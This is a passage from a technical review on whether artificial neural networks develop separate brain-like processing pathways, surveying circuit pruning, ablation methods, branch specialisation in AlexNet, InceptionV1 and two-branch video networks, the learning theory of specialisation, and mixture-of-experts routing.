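Andrade and colleagues measure success by "circuit substitution accuracy", which their conference abstract does not define. Judging by the name, they appear to replace the category node's normal output with the circuit's output, leave the other 999 output nodes alone, and measure how often the network gets the category right. Half of the categories needed no more than 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score. A longer paper by Andrade (2025), *Isolating sparse category computing circuits*, uses one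 set of images to choose the circuit and another to test it, so the circuits are not merely fitted to the images used to choose them.

Removing connections often raised the score above the full network's. The score peaked at a median of 188% of the original, with a median of 13.3% of the connections left. Andrade and colleagues suggest that pathways for different categories interfere with each other, and that inhibition resolves this competition in the full network.

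However, a higher score may not mean better recognition. Suppose that for a photograph of a cat, the cat node receives 3.0 from supporting connections and −1.5 from inhibitory ones, while the dog node's total is 2.0. The cat node's total is only 1.5, so the network outputs "dog". Removing the inhibitory connections raises the cat node's total to 3.0, and the output becomes "cat". But if a photograph of a dog gives the cat node 2.5 of support and the same inhibition, and the dog node's total is still 2.0, the pruned circuit will label the dog a cat too. A score that counts only photographs of cats would rise, even though the network could no longer tell the two animals apart. Whether this explains the 188% depends on how the score treats images of other categories.

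*Certified Circuits (2026)* also reports a rise and fall in image classifiers. A circuit's accuracy on its own is low when the circuit is very small, peaks at an intermediate size, then drops as more nodes are added. The paper attributes the drop to competing or spurious features that enter with the added nodes. In language models, accuracy levelled off instead of dropping. Wang and colleagues' vision transformers, which did best with five nodes per layer, fit the pattern for images.

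Andrade and colleagues also compared the circuits of different categories, and the overlap ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%. Two random circuits that each kept 5% of the connections would share about 2.6% of their combined connections, so if the overlap figures use this measure, some pairs of categories share less than chance would predict. But a thousand categories make 499,500 pairs, so we can't infer much about a typical pair from the two extremes. The abstract also has no comparison with random circuits of the same size.

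Even if the circuits for different categories are nearly identical, a network could still contain a few large routes, each serving many categories. *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026) reports two such routes in AlexNet, one for animate things and one for inanimate things. The paper's pruning method balances excitation and inhibition, which might prevent the problem in the cat example. These routes would be closer in scale to the brain's streams, although both would still serve recognition.

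### Selective nodes and important nodes

Morcos and Barrett, at the AI laboratory DeepMind, deleted nodes from image classifiers and found little relationship between how selective a node was and how much the network depended on it (*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, 2018). So-called cat neurons, which respond only to cats and look like obvious members of a cat route, were no more important than nodes with a confusing mixture of responses. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) even reports that removing object-selective nodes improved classification.

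Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Much Easier Said Than Done* that a node's selectivity predicts its importance only in combination with its activity. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they sorted the nodes in every AlexNet layer into four equal bands by selectivity, the difference between a node's average activation for that class and for other classes. They then split each band into four by overall activity, which gave 16 groups of equal size, and removed one group at a time. They measured the damage by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all its possible answers.

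Removing the group that was both most selective and most active usually did far more damage than removing its neighbours. For bookcases, removing that group from the third convolutional layer pushed the correct answer down nearly 300 places in the network's ranking. For juncos, a kind of bird, the worst drop was under 60 places and came from the second-to-last layer. The most vulnerable layer therefore varies by class, which is a problem for any study that lesions the same layer for every class.

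Hayne and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify a target class from each group's activations. The classifiers were most accurate with the most selective groups, including groups that preferred other classes. Removing the groups that preferred other classes barely affected the network's own recognition of the target class, so information can be present in a set of nodes without the network using it.

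The result held in three other networks, which the researchers tested on eight classes, but it was weaker in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where several other groups also mattered. The finding may explain why Morcos and Barrett saw so little effect. They sorted nodes by selectivity alone, which mixes active nodes with nearly inactive ones. High activity alone isn't a good guide to a node's importance either, since removing the most active nodes from Wang and colleagues' supervised transformers hardly changed their accuracy.

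Meyes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with networks that classify digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They removed nodes one by one and recorded the effect on each class. In the clothing network, almost three times as many nodes had their largest effect on trousers as on the next class they examined, and removing some nodes improved accuracy on that other class. For a given class, the most active nodes, the most selective nodes and the nodes whose removal had the most effect were different groups. So some sets of nodes matter more for particular classes, but choosing them by activity or selectivity would often pick the wrong ones.

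### What nodes respond to and what they affect

These mismatches may arise because a node's "function" can mean either what it responds to or how it affects the network's answer. Two nodes that respond to stripes would look alike in recordings of their responses, even if one pushes the answer towards "zebra" and the other towards "pedestrian crossing". A node for whiskers and a node for paws would look different in such recordings, even though both push the answer towards "cat".

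Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, measured how often the two views disagree. They call a comparison of responses "upstream" and a comparison of effects "downstream". For a pair of nodes i and j, one upstream measure is the covariance of their activations over K images:

S = |Σₖ (hᵢ(xₖ) − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ(xₖ) − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1)

Here hᵢ(xₖ) is node i's activation for image k, and h̄ᵢ is its average. The measure is high if the two nodes rise and fall together, or if one rises whenever the other falls. A downstream measure uses the network's error L:

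S = |Σₖ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ| / K

Lange and colleagues used four upstream and four downstream measures of how similar two nodes are. One of these is high if changing one node alters how much the other affects the error. They applied the measures to 249 small networks trained to recognise digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 nodes, and divided every layer into groups of similar nodes by maximising modularity.

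The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which nodes belonged together, and so did the downstream measures. But upstream and downstream groupings of the same layer agreed little. This disagreement was already present in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly.

A method that follows strong activations, like Lyu and colleagues' tracing, may find different routes from a method that ranks nodes by the effect of removing them, as Dobs and colleagues did. Both results can be correct, but a claim about the route for a class is incomplete unless it says how the route is defined. The case for two pathways in the brain is stronger in this respect, because recordings of what cells respond to and lesion studies of what they are needed for identify the same areas. Lange and colleagues studied only small networks, one layer at a time, so the two kinds of measurement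 may agree better in larger networks.

Their work also explains why dropout makes networks look more modular. They had expected it to do the opposite by spreading each function over many nodes. Instead, groups of nodes became near-copies of each other, probably so that one could fill in when another was off. A network that divides more cleanly into groups can therefore have more spare copies without its groups being more specialised.

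### Backup nodes

Copies are a serious problem for ablation. If two nodes carry the same signal and the network needs only one, removing either does nothing, and an experimenter who removes nodes one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Mu and colleagues suspected such backups when they removed links between related concepts from their digit network. Removing a few had almost no effect, but after they had removed nearly 30%, accuracy fell sharply to about 50%, the same as guessing whether a digit is odd or even.

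The researchers also removed connections that were not part of any conceptual pathway. After they had removed almost 95% of these, accuracy was still around 60%, though that is only ten points better than guessing. Removing these connections therefore did reduce accuracy, but clearly less than removing the conceptual ones. The difference was less clear in further tests, where removing the conceptual connections did not always cause the steepest decline.

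Even a large loss from removing one node leaves its role uncertain. As Meyes and colleagues point out, the node may be important on its own, or it may be one link in an important path. Removing nodes in pairs can help to separate these cases. The figures below are hypothetical losses of accuracy for two nodes in successive layers:

| How A and B are related | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
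|---|---|---|---|
| B only passes on A's signal, which has no other way through | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| A and B contribute separately | 20 points | 20 points | 40 points |
| A and B are backups for each other | 0 points | 0 points | 20 points |

If A and B form a chain, removing B does no further harm once A is gone. Real losses won't match this pattern exactly, because accuracy cannot fall below zero and the effects of separate removals don't simply add up. Comparing the loss from removing A alone with the loss from removing both is still closer to the purpose of the crossed-lesion experiments than removing a whole route at once, because it tests whether one node depends on the other.

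### Zero or the average

Ablation can also do damage that has little to do with the missing information. Suppose a node's activation is always between 4 and 6, and the next node subtracts 4.5 from it, giving a sum between −0.5 and 1.5. If the experimenter sets the first node to zero, the sum becomes −4.5, a value that never occurred in training. Later layers may then respond in ways that reveal nothing about the first node's normal function.

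Hayne and colleagues and Meyes and colleagues used zero. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction (2026)* instead replaces each removed unit with its average activation, calculated on examples not used in the test. In the example above, the next node's sum would then be 0.5 for every image. It would carry no information about the picture but stay within its usual range.

The choice of replacement value can decide whether a route passes the test of self-sufficiency. In the small network from the first section, the route failed because setting C's three neighbours to zero cut the sum at D from 1.0 to 0.4, below the 0.7 needed for "cat". If the neighbours' activations of 0.5 on cat pictures are also their averages over all pictures, replacing them with those averages keeps the sum at 1.0, and the route passes. But the neighbours now supply 0.6 whatever the picture shows,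 so C has to supply only a little over 0.1 to produce "cat".

Replacing a node's activation with its average also has problems. If a node has an activation of zero for half of all images and 10 for the rest, its average is 5, a value it never takes, whereas zero is normal for it. The choice of images matters too, because averages taken over cat pictures alone push the network towards answering "cat". A result is more convincing if it holds both with zeros and with averages over mixed images.

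### Whole routes and random routes

Several recent studies of transformers test whole circuits. *Circuit Condensation (2026)* compares them most directly with random sets of connections. Its method alternates between removing connections and retraining the network to keep one chosen behaviour. Circuits that ended with 16 connections or fewer had an accuracy of 0.965, while random sets of the same size had an accuracy of 0.001, even after retraining. No random set matched the circuit in any of the 32 cases.

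The study also replaced the circuit's attention heads with other heads from the same layers. Median accuracy fell by 0.62, and 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than chance. Adding a random connection changed nothing, so disturbing the circuit was not enough to cause the collapse. These controls hold the size and layers constant and show that the particular heads matter. But the retraining deliberately concentrates a behaviour in a few connections, so a circuit this small may not have existed in the original network.

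In networks without such retraining, how well a circuit works depends heavily on how researchers search for it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism (2026)* compared two search methods at equal circuit sizes in language models with more than 160 million weights. ACDC removes connections step by step and checks the effect on the output each time, and its circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy. EAP-IG scores each connection separately and keeps the best, and its circuits kept only 2–15%. According to the paper, connections selected separately may not join up. This is evidence that links between layers matter, because individually important connections can fail if together they do not form a route.

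A circuit that works may still be a poor description of the network. *APP (2025)* compared pruning with path patching, which changes the signal that one part of a model sends to another and measures the result. Pruned circuits could preserve performance, but they had to be larger than those from path patching and did not capture how attention heads work together.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits (2025)* tried to make circuits easier to isolate by training models with most of their weights set to zero, then pruning them to find small circuits for simple programming tasks. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the pruning could also produce a circuit that did well on a nonsensical task. Some nodes functioned differently in the circuit than in the original model, and the circuit and model behaved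 very differently on inputs slightly unlike those used for pruning. This last result suggests testing whether the two make the same mistakes on new inputs.

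## Networks built with parallel branches

Different search methods can find different circuits in the same trained network, so the boundaries between routes are often unclear. Some networks avoid this problem because their designers divided them into branches that run side by side for several layers without exchanging signals. Since these boundaries are known in advance, researchers can study whether training gives the branches different functions.

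### AlexNet's two halves

The earliest well-known example is AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They divided it between two graphics processors to train it efficiently. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) explains that the first two layers therefore form two branches, which cannot exchange signals until they join after the second layer.

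After training, the first layer of one branch contained black-and-white Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes of a particular orientation and width. The first layer of the other branch contained detectors for broad areas of colour. AlexNet's designers noticed this division but had not planned it. Voss and colleagues generated the images that most strongly activated each node and found that the division continued in the second layer.

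AlexNet's later layers also have branches, but the division there is much less clear. Voss and colleagues describe dozens of small clusters of nodes, each in one branch or the other, and say it is hard to be confident that these are more than noise.

Voss and colleagues compare the early split to the stripes within area V2 of the primate brain, and credit the comparison to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault. Some of these stripes respond to orientation or brightness, while others contain colour-selective cells. The split is less like the division between the ventral and dorsal pathways, since colour and edges both help with recognising objects.

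### Curves and colours in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is an image classifier with nine blocks of four parallel branches each. The branches differ in number of nodes and filter size. Specialisation was often clearest in the smallest branch, whose filters cover 5 × 5 positions.

In an early layer called mixed3a, this branch has 32 of the 256 nodes and all nine of the layer's detectors for black-and-white versus colour. In the next layer, mixed3b, it has 96 of the 480 nodes and all 30 of the curve-related features, including circles and spirals. The 5 × 5 branch of a later layer, mixed4a, seemed to specialise in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but the researchers had not classified all of that layer's nodes and gave no count.

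If each detector were equally likely to be any node in its layer, the chance of finding all of them in the 5 × 5 branch would be about

- (32/256)⁹, or 1 in 134 million, for the nine colour detectors
- (96/480)³⁰, or 1 in 10²¹, for the 30 curve features.

Voss and colleagues probably chose these examples because they were striking, so the figures overstate the evidence somewhat. Random placement is still very unlikely. Even if 10,000 other combinations of feature and branch would have been as surprising as the colour detectors, the chance of random placement producing at least one of them would be only about 1 in 13,000.

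Filter size is a more serious alternative explanation. Larger filters may be better at detecting curves, so curve detectors would gather in the 5 × 5 branch even if the separation between branches had no effect. Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent and contain fairly similar features. If filter size alone mattered, the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3a should have some curve detectors and that of mixed3b some colour detectors, but neither does. This is a good argument that filter size isn't the whole explanation, although it could still contribute. AlexNet avoids this problem because its two halves had the same design.

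Voss and colleagues suggest that specialisation grows through a feedback loop. If the first layer of a branch happens to have a few more colour detectors, the second layer can build colour features more easily. Training then favours first-layer nodes that feed into those features, which adds more colour detectors. This would lead the layers within a branch to specialise in the same kind of feature, and different branches to specialise in different kinds. They present the loop as an intuition and did not test it, for example by giving one branch a few extra colour detectors at the start.

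They also regard the blocks of residual networks as a kind of branch and report that these blocks often specialise in very deep networks such as ResNet-152. However, each block's input includes what earlier blocks have added, so the blocks are much less separate than the branches in AlexNet.

### How often the division recurs

The split between colour and black-and-white appears consistently when researchers retrain AlexNet. It also appears in other designs whose first few layers have two branches, and in networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. Voss and colleagues don't say how many networks they trained, and they describe the evidence for other recurring specialisations, such as branches for curves, as anecdotal.

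This is close to the consistency across training runs that Cook and colleagues require of a pathway. It also suggests that something in natural photographs, or in the way networks process them, makes colour and edges easy to separate.

### The conjecture about ordinary networks

Voss and colleagues propose that the same division already exists in networks without branches. On this view, colour nodes in an ordinary network connect mainly to other colour nodes, and adding branches only makes the existing groups easier to see.

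To test this, they took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, where there are no branches, and ignored their signs. They used singular value decomposition to find the main patterns in how strongly the nodes connect. The largest pattern separated colour nodes from black-and-white ones, both in a network trained on ImageNet and in one trained on Places. The second seemed to separate nodes by frequency, meaning how fine their preferred stripes or patches are.

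The second pattern led to a prediction: a first layer with four branches should also divide by frequency. Voss and colleagues trained a small network with four branches and found

- high-frequency black-and-white features
- medium-frequency features, mostly black-and-white
- medium-frequency colour features
- low-frequency colour features.

A prediction that comes true is better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards, but the analysis of ordinary networks covers only the weights between two early layers. The method also finds a leading pattern when connections change gradually, with no gap between two groups. The researchers did not compare these networks with ones whose weights had been shuffled, as in the work on clusters, which would have shown whether colour and black-and-white nodes are more separate than expected by chance. They also did not remove either group to see what the network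 could no longer do. The conjecture is therefore plausible for the earliest layers but largely untested for a route through the whole network.

In a comment published with the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes point out that many in their field would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental instructions. If separate branches specialise without such instructions, they note, the brain may only need a mechanism that separates its pathways, and experience could then make each one specialise.

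### Two branches that predict video

A dorsal pathway does little to help a network classify photographs. Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021) therefore trained networks on video in *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, using a task called contrastive predictive coding. The network turns part of a clip into a list of numbers and predicts the list for the next part. This is called self-supervised learning, because the right answers come from the clip itself rather than from labels.

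The study compared an ordinary single-branch residual network with one that split after the first convolutional layer into two identical branches and joined their outputs at the end. Each branch had 10 residual blocks and half as many channels as the single-branch network. The two-branch network had fewer weights, 285,000 versus 435,000, because there were no connections between its branches. It predicted almost as well: the right continuation was among its top three choices 93.5% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the single-branch network.

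To see what the branches had learned, the researchers used recordings from the visual cortex of mice that had watched 30-second natural films. They divided the films into blocks of 15 frames and measured how similar the responses of the cells in each brain area were for every pair of blocks. They did the same for every layer of the networks and compared the two sets of similarities. A layer scores highly if the pairs of blocks that produce similar responses in it also produce similar responses in the brain area. The final scores are percentages of the agreement between different mice, which allows for noise in the recordings.

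The division into ventral and dorsal areas is less clear in mice than in monkeys. Bakhtiari and colleagues treated VISlm as the most ventral area and VISam as the most dorsal, then grouped the other three areas by which of these two they resembled more. This put the primary visual cortex in the ventral group, although it feeds both pathways. Comparing a network with VISam is therefore the clearest test of whether it has learned dorsal-like representations.

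| Network | Training task | Match to ventral areas | Match to VISam |
|---|---|---|---|
| One branch | Predicting video | Better than untrained | No better than untrained |
| Two branches | Predicting video | Better than untrained, in one branch | Much better than untrained, in the other branch |
| One branch | Naming actions in video | Better than untrained | Poor |
| Two branches | Naming actions in video | Better than untrained, in both branches | Poor |

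Both the two branches and the prediction task were necessary in these experiments. Bakhtiari and colleagues found mostly ventral-like responses in a network with one branch. When they trained a two-branch network on labelled actions instead of prediction, both branches learned similar, ventral-like responses. A network trained to classify ImageNet photographs matched VISam less well than an untrained network did. Extra capacity can't explain the dorsal match, because the two-branch network was smaller than the one-branch network. Dividing the network into more than two branches did not improve the match.

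The single-branch network matched the other dorsal area, VISal, about as well as the two-branch network did, and it matched two of the three ventral areas slightly better.

The researchers attribute the difference to competition. To predict a film, a network must represent what an object is and how it moves independently of each other. These requirements conflict, and in a single branch the nodes for recognising shape may develop at the expense of those for motion because they reduce the prediction error more. A second branch allows the nodes for motion to develop. Artificial films in which shape and motion vary independently would test this explanation more directly. Bakhtiari and colleagues suggest this test but did not carry it out.

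### Tests of what and where

The researchers also compared the branches without using brain recordings. They trained a simple classifier on each branch's output, first to recognise the objects in CIFAR-10 and then to tell whether a field of dots was moving up, down, left or right. The ventral-like branch did better on objects and the dorsal-like branch did better on motion.

The dot task becomes harder when fewer dots move together. When the share moving together fell from 100% to 50%, the ventral-like branch became much less accurate, while the dorsal-like branch declined only a little. At 20%, the dorsal-like branch was right almost 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Showing more frames made the dorsal-like branch more accurate, which means it could combine information over time, but the ventral-like branch fell to about the level of guessing.

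This pattern has the form of a double dissociation, but it is based on information that a classifier can extract from each branch, and the network itself may not use that information. Switching off one branch and measuring which predictions get worse would be closer to a lesion experiment.

Bakhtiari and colleagues also generated the videos that most strongly activated each branch. According to their project page, the videos for the ventral-like branch showed mostly still textures with some local movement, while those for the dorsal-like branch showed movement spread across the picture.

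Güçlü and van Gerven had found in an earlier brain-scan study that a network trained to name actions did match dorsal areas in people. Bakhtiari and colleagues suggest that scans are too slow to capture fast changes in the dorsal pathway and so favour slower features. The studies also used different species, so the failure of supervised training here may not be general. Bakhtiari and colleagues accept that a different set of supervised tasks might be enough.

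### Which branch takes which job

The two branches start with the same architecture, so it doesn't determine which one becomes dorsal-like. Bakhtiari (2022), in *Modeling specialized pathways of mammalian visual system with Artificial Neural Networks*, reports that the roles depend on the random starting weights and can swap between training runs. The outcome depended mainly on a small statistical difference between the branches at the start.

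Training one branch to also estimate the viewer's own movement produced a better dorsal-like branch but did not fully determine which branch took that role. Training one branch on the viewer's movement before the joint training did fully determine it. The dorsal role therefore went to whichever branch already had an advantage, even though the joint training treated both branches alike.

To measure consistency across training runs, experimenters first have to match the branches by function. If they averaged the first branch over many runs, they might find no specialisation, because that branch would be ventral-like in some runs and dorsal-like in others.

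### Why a small lead can grow

*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) gives a theory of how small differences become large ones. It studies linear networks, in which each node outputs the weighted sum of its inputs without applying a non-linear function. A deep linear network can compute only what a single linear layer could, but its training still depends on depth and is simple enough to analyse exactly.

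The theory breaks the task into separate features. For example, a network might learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One feature covers what all four share, such as the ability to grow. A second separates animals from plants, a third separates the bird from the fish, and a fourth separates the tree from the flower. Each feature has a strength, s, which the network has to reproduce. If the network has two branches, their outputs for a feature must add up to s, but the theory's equations allow any split, from equal shares to one branch supplying everything.

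The simplest version of the argument appears in Shi (2022), *Representations in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, a doctoral dissertation. It assumes that every branch has D weights for each feature, one after another, and that all the weights within a branch are equal. A branch with weight w then outputs w multiplied by itself D times, or w^D. During training, the weight of the first branch changes according to

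dw₁/dt ∝ w₁^(D−1) × (s − w₁^D − w₂^D)

The bracket is the remaining error, which is the same for both branches. The factor in front is how much the branch's output responds to a change in one of its weights, which depends on the size of the other D − 1 weights. Dividing both sides by w₁ gives the proportional growth rate:

(dw₁/dt) / w₁ ∝ w₁^(D−2) × (s − w₁^D − w₂^D)

When D is 2, the first factor is 1 whatever the weight is, so both branches grow by the same percentage and the ratio between them never changes. When D is above 2, the branch with the larger weight grows by a larger percentage. Its lead increases until the two outputs add up to s and the error disappears.

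For example, suppose s is 1 and the branches start with weights of 0.10 and 0.08. If D is 2, their outputs start at 0.0100 and 0.0064. Their ratio stays at 1.56, and training ends with outputs of about 0.61 and 0.39.

If D is 3, the equations keep the difference between 1/w₂ and 1/w₁ constant. It starts at 12.5 − 10 = 2.5. At the end, w₁ is about 0.992, so 1/w₁ is 1.008 and 1/w₂ is 3.508, which makes w₂ about 0.285. Cubing each weight gives outputs of about 0.98 and 0.02.

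| Weights in sequence (D) | Starting outputs | Final outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0100 and 0.0064 | 0.61 and 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.0010 and 0.0005 | 0.98 and 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.0001 and 0.00004 | 0.9997 and 0.0003 |

The size of the starting weights matters as well as their ratio. If D is 3 and the weights start at 0.5 and 0.4, the first branch has the same 25% lead, but its final output is only about three times the second's, because the branches reach the target before the gap between them grows large.

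### From equal weights to random ones

Real networks do not start with equal weights. The conference paper by Shi and colleagues begins with random weights in very wide layers. In its coordinates, every weight in a branch starts at 1 except the last, which starts at 0. Two infinitely wide branches would therefore start identical and share every feature equally.

In a network of finite width, chance differences give one branch a small lead. Shi and colleagues show that for a strong feature, the relationship between the branches approaches the one in the equal-weights formula, so a small lead grows more when the branches are deeper. The formula is therefore a good guide to the effect of depth, but its exact numbers don't apply to every random initialization.

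They tested the theory by simulating two branches, each 1,000 nodes wide, which learned 15 properties of eight items. With D = 2, the branches shared the features roughly equally. The division was uneven at D = 3 and D = 4, and at D = 7 the strongest features were concentrated in one branch or the other. A different random start changed which branch had which features, as in Bakhtiari's video networks.

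The general trend was the same when they added a non-linear function after each layer, either ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, or tanh, which compresses every sum into the range from −1 to 1. They trained networks with D = 2, 3, 4 and 7 using each function, and the deeper ones again tended to concentrate features in one branch, so the effect doesn't depend on exact linearity. But the tasks were very small compared with recognising photographs, and the features may not separate so neatly in a large non-linear network.

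### What the theory leaves unexplained

The branches compete separately for each feature. Shi and colleagues note that different features will not necessarily end up in different branches, so one branch could win several related features, a random mixture or even all of them. If two branches had even chances of winning each of eight features, independently of the others, one branch would win all eight about once in 128 runs.

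AlexNet's branches are more orderly than this. Colour detectors cluster in the same branch, and the same grouping recurs in separate runs. The feedback loop that Voss and colleagues proposed could explain this, because colour features in successive layers are useful to each other. In the linear theory, the features are independent by construction, so learning one gives a branch no advantage in learning another.

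The theory also does not easily explain why the smallest branch in InceptionV1 contained all the detectors of a certain kind. In Shi's dissertation, a branch with more nodes tends to start with a larger output for every feature. With D = 2 it ends up with a share proportional to its width, and with deeper branches its advantage increases. Width alone should therefore favour the larger branches. InceptionV1 does not directly contradict the theory, because its branches also differ in their filters, which the theory does not cover.

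*A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) treats training as a race between two pathways with one hidden node each. Specialisation occurs when one pathway finishes learning before the other has properly begun. The paper finds that an imbalance between a pathway's starting weights can cause this. So even a network with one hidden layer can specialise if its starting weights are unequal in the right way, although the ratio between its branches would never change if the weights were equal.

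### Large training steps

Shi and colleagues' equations describe training in infinitely small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that larger steps can undo the specialisation. Early in training, each feature becomes concentrated in one branch, as the earlier theory predicts. The weights then oscillate, and the features spread back across the branches.

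This is because a solution that relies on one branch is more sensitive to changes in the weights. When training is near a solution, a step that is too large overshoots and leaves the weights farther from the solution than before. The largest safe step is 2 divided by the sharpness, which measures how steeply the error rises around the solution. A sharpness of 3, for example, allows steps of up to 2/3.

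In the worked example with D = 3, the sharpness is 3 when one branch supplies the whole output. When two branches share the output equally, each weight is about 0.79 and the sharpness is about 2.4, which allows steps of up to 0.84. A step size of 0.75 is therefore too large for the one-branch solution but small enough for the shared one. Kim and Lee prove that sharing reduces the sharpness more when there are more branches and when the branches are deeper. Depth therefore encourages specialisation early in training and, if the steps are large, sharing later.

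This weakens the case for treating specialisation as an inevitable result of training deep branches, but AlexNet and the video networks still developed specialised branches under ordinary training with finite steps. Kim and Lee's proof concerns linear networks, and the tasks in the AlexNet and video experiments may favour separation for other reasons. Training the same branched image classifier at several step sizes would help settle which effect is stronger in practice.

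### How separate the branches must be

The branches in these models are not connected until they join, whereas the brain's pathways exchange signals at many points. Adding a few connections between the branches might preserve the division of labour or make it unnecessary.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) examined whether structural separation leads to functional specialisation, using a deliberately simple network of two connected modules. Three measures of specialisation all increased as the connections between the modules became sparser. But specialisation was assured only when the modules were almost completely separate, and networks with moderately separate modules could show almost none. A cluster of strongly connected nodes is therefore weak evidence of a distinct function, and the paper gives the same warning about brain data.

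A designer may still have good reason to separate only part of a network. In *Computational Advantages of Pathway Specialization for Object Recognition and Visually-guided Grasping*, Mirebrahimi, Plaut and Behrmann (2026) trained networks to recognise objects and choose where to grasp them, using about 150,000 images of some 450 objects. One network had a single route, while another of equal capacity had shared early layers and then split into two branches.

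The split network learned to grasp in fewer rounds of training and recognised objects just as well as a network trained on recognition alone. The researchers also tested the networks on viewpoints, objects and whole categories that were not in the training data. Both networks that learned the two tasks together improved more at grasping than a network trained only to grasp, but on new categories only the split network did. The researchers' analysis of the training signals suggests that the split reduced interference between the tasks in the later layers, and that the shared early layers helped with both.

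That result shows why separate routes can be useful when a network is trained on two tasks. It does not show that training would have created them, because the researchers chose where to split the network. The same limit applies to AlexNet, the video networks and the linear theory. In all of them, a branch can keep its advantage because the other branch cannot use its nodes. In an ordinary network, a node in the next layer can take input from both groups of nodes, so the groups have no fixed boundary to specialise around.

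Of these experiments, the single-branch video network comes closest to testing what happens without a boundary. In a talk with the same title as the video paper, Richards (2022) says that this network contained some dorsal-like nodes, but not many. Those nodes might have formed a small pathway or been scattered through the network with no special connection to each other. Finding out would require tracing the links between the nodes, then removing the nodes to see whether the network became worse at predicting motion in particular.

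## Training pressures that make pathways form

Designers can keep branches apart by leaving out the connections between them. They can also leave the connections in place and change what training rewards, so that separate routes form only if they help the network. Cook and colleagues took the second approach in the experiments for which they devised their three tests of a pathway. Other researchers have trained one network on unrelated tasks, or rewarded nodes for responding like their neighbours.

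### Three layers of unequal experts

Cook and colleagues used a mixture-of-experts network. Each layer contains several modules, called experts, and a small network, called the router, that sets how much each expert contributes. Their network has three layers with three experts in each: one with 16 nodes, one with 32, and a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged. The 16-node and 32-node experts are gated recurrent units, small networks that retain information from one moment to the next. At every moment, the router gives the three experts weights that add up to 1, and the layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results.

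The network learned 82 cognitive tasks, each a short series of signals over time. It had to output zero during a waiting period and then give the correct response. The simplest tasks only required it to repeat an input value, while harder ones required it to compare several stimuli, retain one through a delay, or produce an answer that drifted in a set direction.

To describe the route that a task used, Cook and colleagues calculated its "learned pathway complexity":

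LPC = (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ(t) × sⱼ²

Here wⱼ(t) is the router's weight for expert j at time t, sⱼ is the number of nodes in that expert, and T is the number of time steps. The skip connection counts as size 0. If a layer gives a constant weight of 0.5 to the skip connection, 0.4 to the small expert and 0.1 to the large one, its complexity is

0.5 × 0² + 0.4 × 16² + 0.1 × 32² = 102.4 + 102.4 = 204.8

Adding up the values for the three layers gives one number per task, or 82 per trained network. Cook and colleagues trained 20 networks in each setup and correlated these sets of 82 numbers between runs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the runs matched perfectly in which tasks needed more complex routes.

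| What training rewarded | Mean correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Correct responses only (baseline) | 0.03 |
| Correct responses and low complexity | 0.15 |
| The same, with the cost scaled by performance | 0.71 |
| The same, with expert dropout | 0.51 |

The second setup adds the complexity, multiplied by 0.00001, to the error that training tries to reduce. This fixed penalty can lead the network to rely on skip connections before it has learned a task, so the third setup divides the penalty by the network's current error on the task. For the layer in the example, the penalty is about 0.002 when the error is 1 and about 0.2 when the error is 0.01. The network can use its large experts with little penalty while it is learning, and training then increasingly favors moving the task to smaller ones.

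### Size as a cause of consistency

The baseline networks all had the same number of layers and the same expert sizes, but their routes were almost uncorrelated between training runs. This agrees with the earlier calculations about layer width, although those were about agreement between images in one network.

But the penalty that did produce consistent routes depends on expert size. In every run, it is four times as high for the large expert as for the small one, so training pushes every network away from the same expert. Size therefore mattered a great deal once training penalized it. A useful control would be a network with three equally large experts and arbitrary penalties of 0, 256 and 1,024. If its routes were just as consistent, the penalty rather than size would be responsible.

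The correlations are limited evidence about routes, because different routes can have the same complexity. The example layer has a complexity of 204.8, but so does a layer that gives 0.8 to the small expert and 0.2 to the skip connection, and so does one that gives 0.2 to the large expert and 0.8 to the skip connection. Two networks can also have the same total if one does its heavy processing in the first layer and the other in the third. A correlation of 0.71 therefore shows that the amount of processing each task received was consistent across runs, but not that the runs used the same experts.

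The measure can also miss a division of tasks that recurs across runs. If experts swap roles between runs, as the branches of Bakhtiari's video networks did, two networks could separate the same groups of tasks and still have negatively correlated complexity figures. The average correlation over many pairs of runs could then be near zero. *Brain-Like Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025), a shorter conference paper by the same team, does say the baseline correlations vary between pairs of runs.

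Cook and colleagues' other results count against this explanation, since groups of tasks in the baseline networks did not seem to use very different combinations of experts. Still, comparing runs by which tasks share a route would be better, because it doesn't depend on which expert performs which function.

### Blocking the low-weight experts

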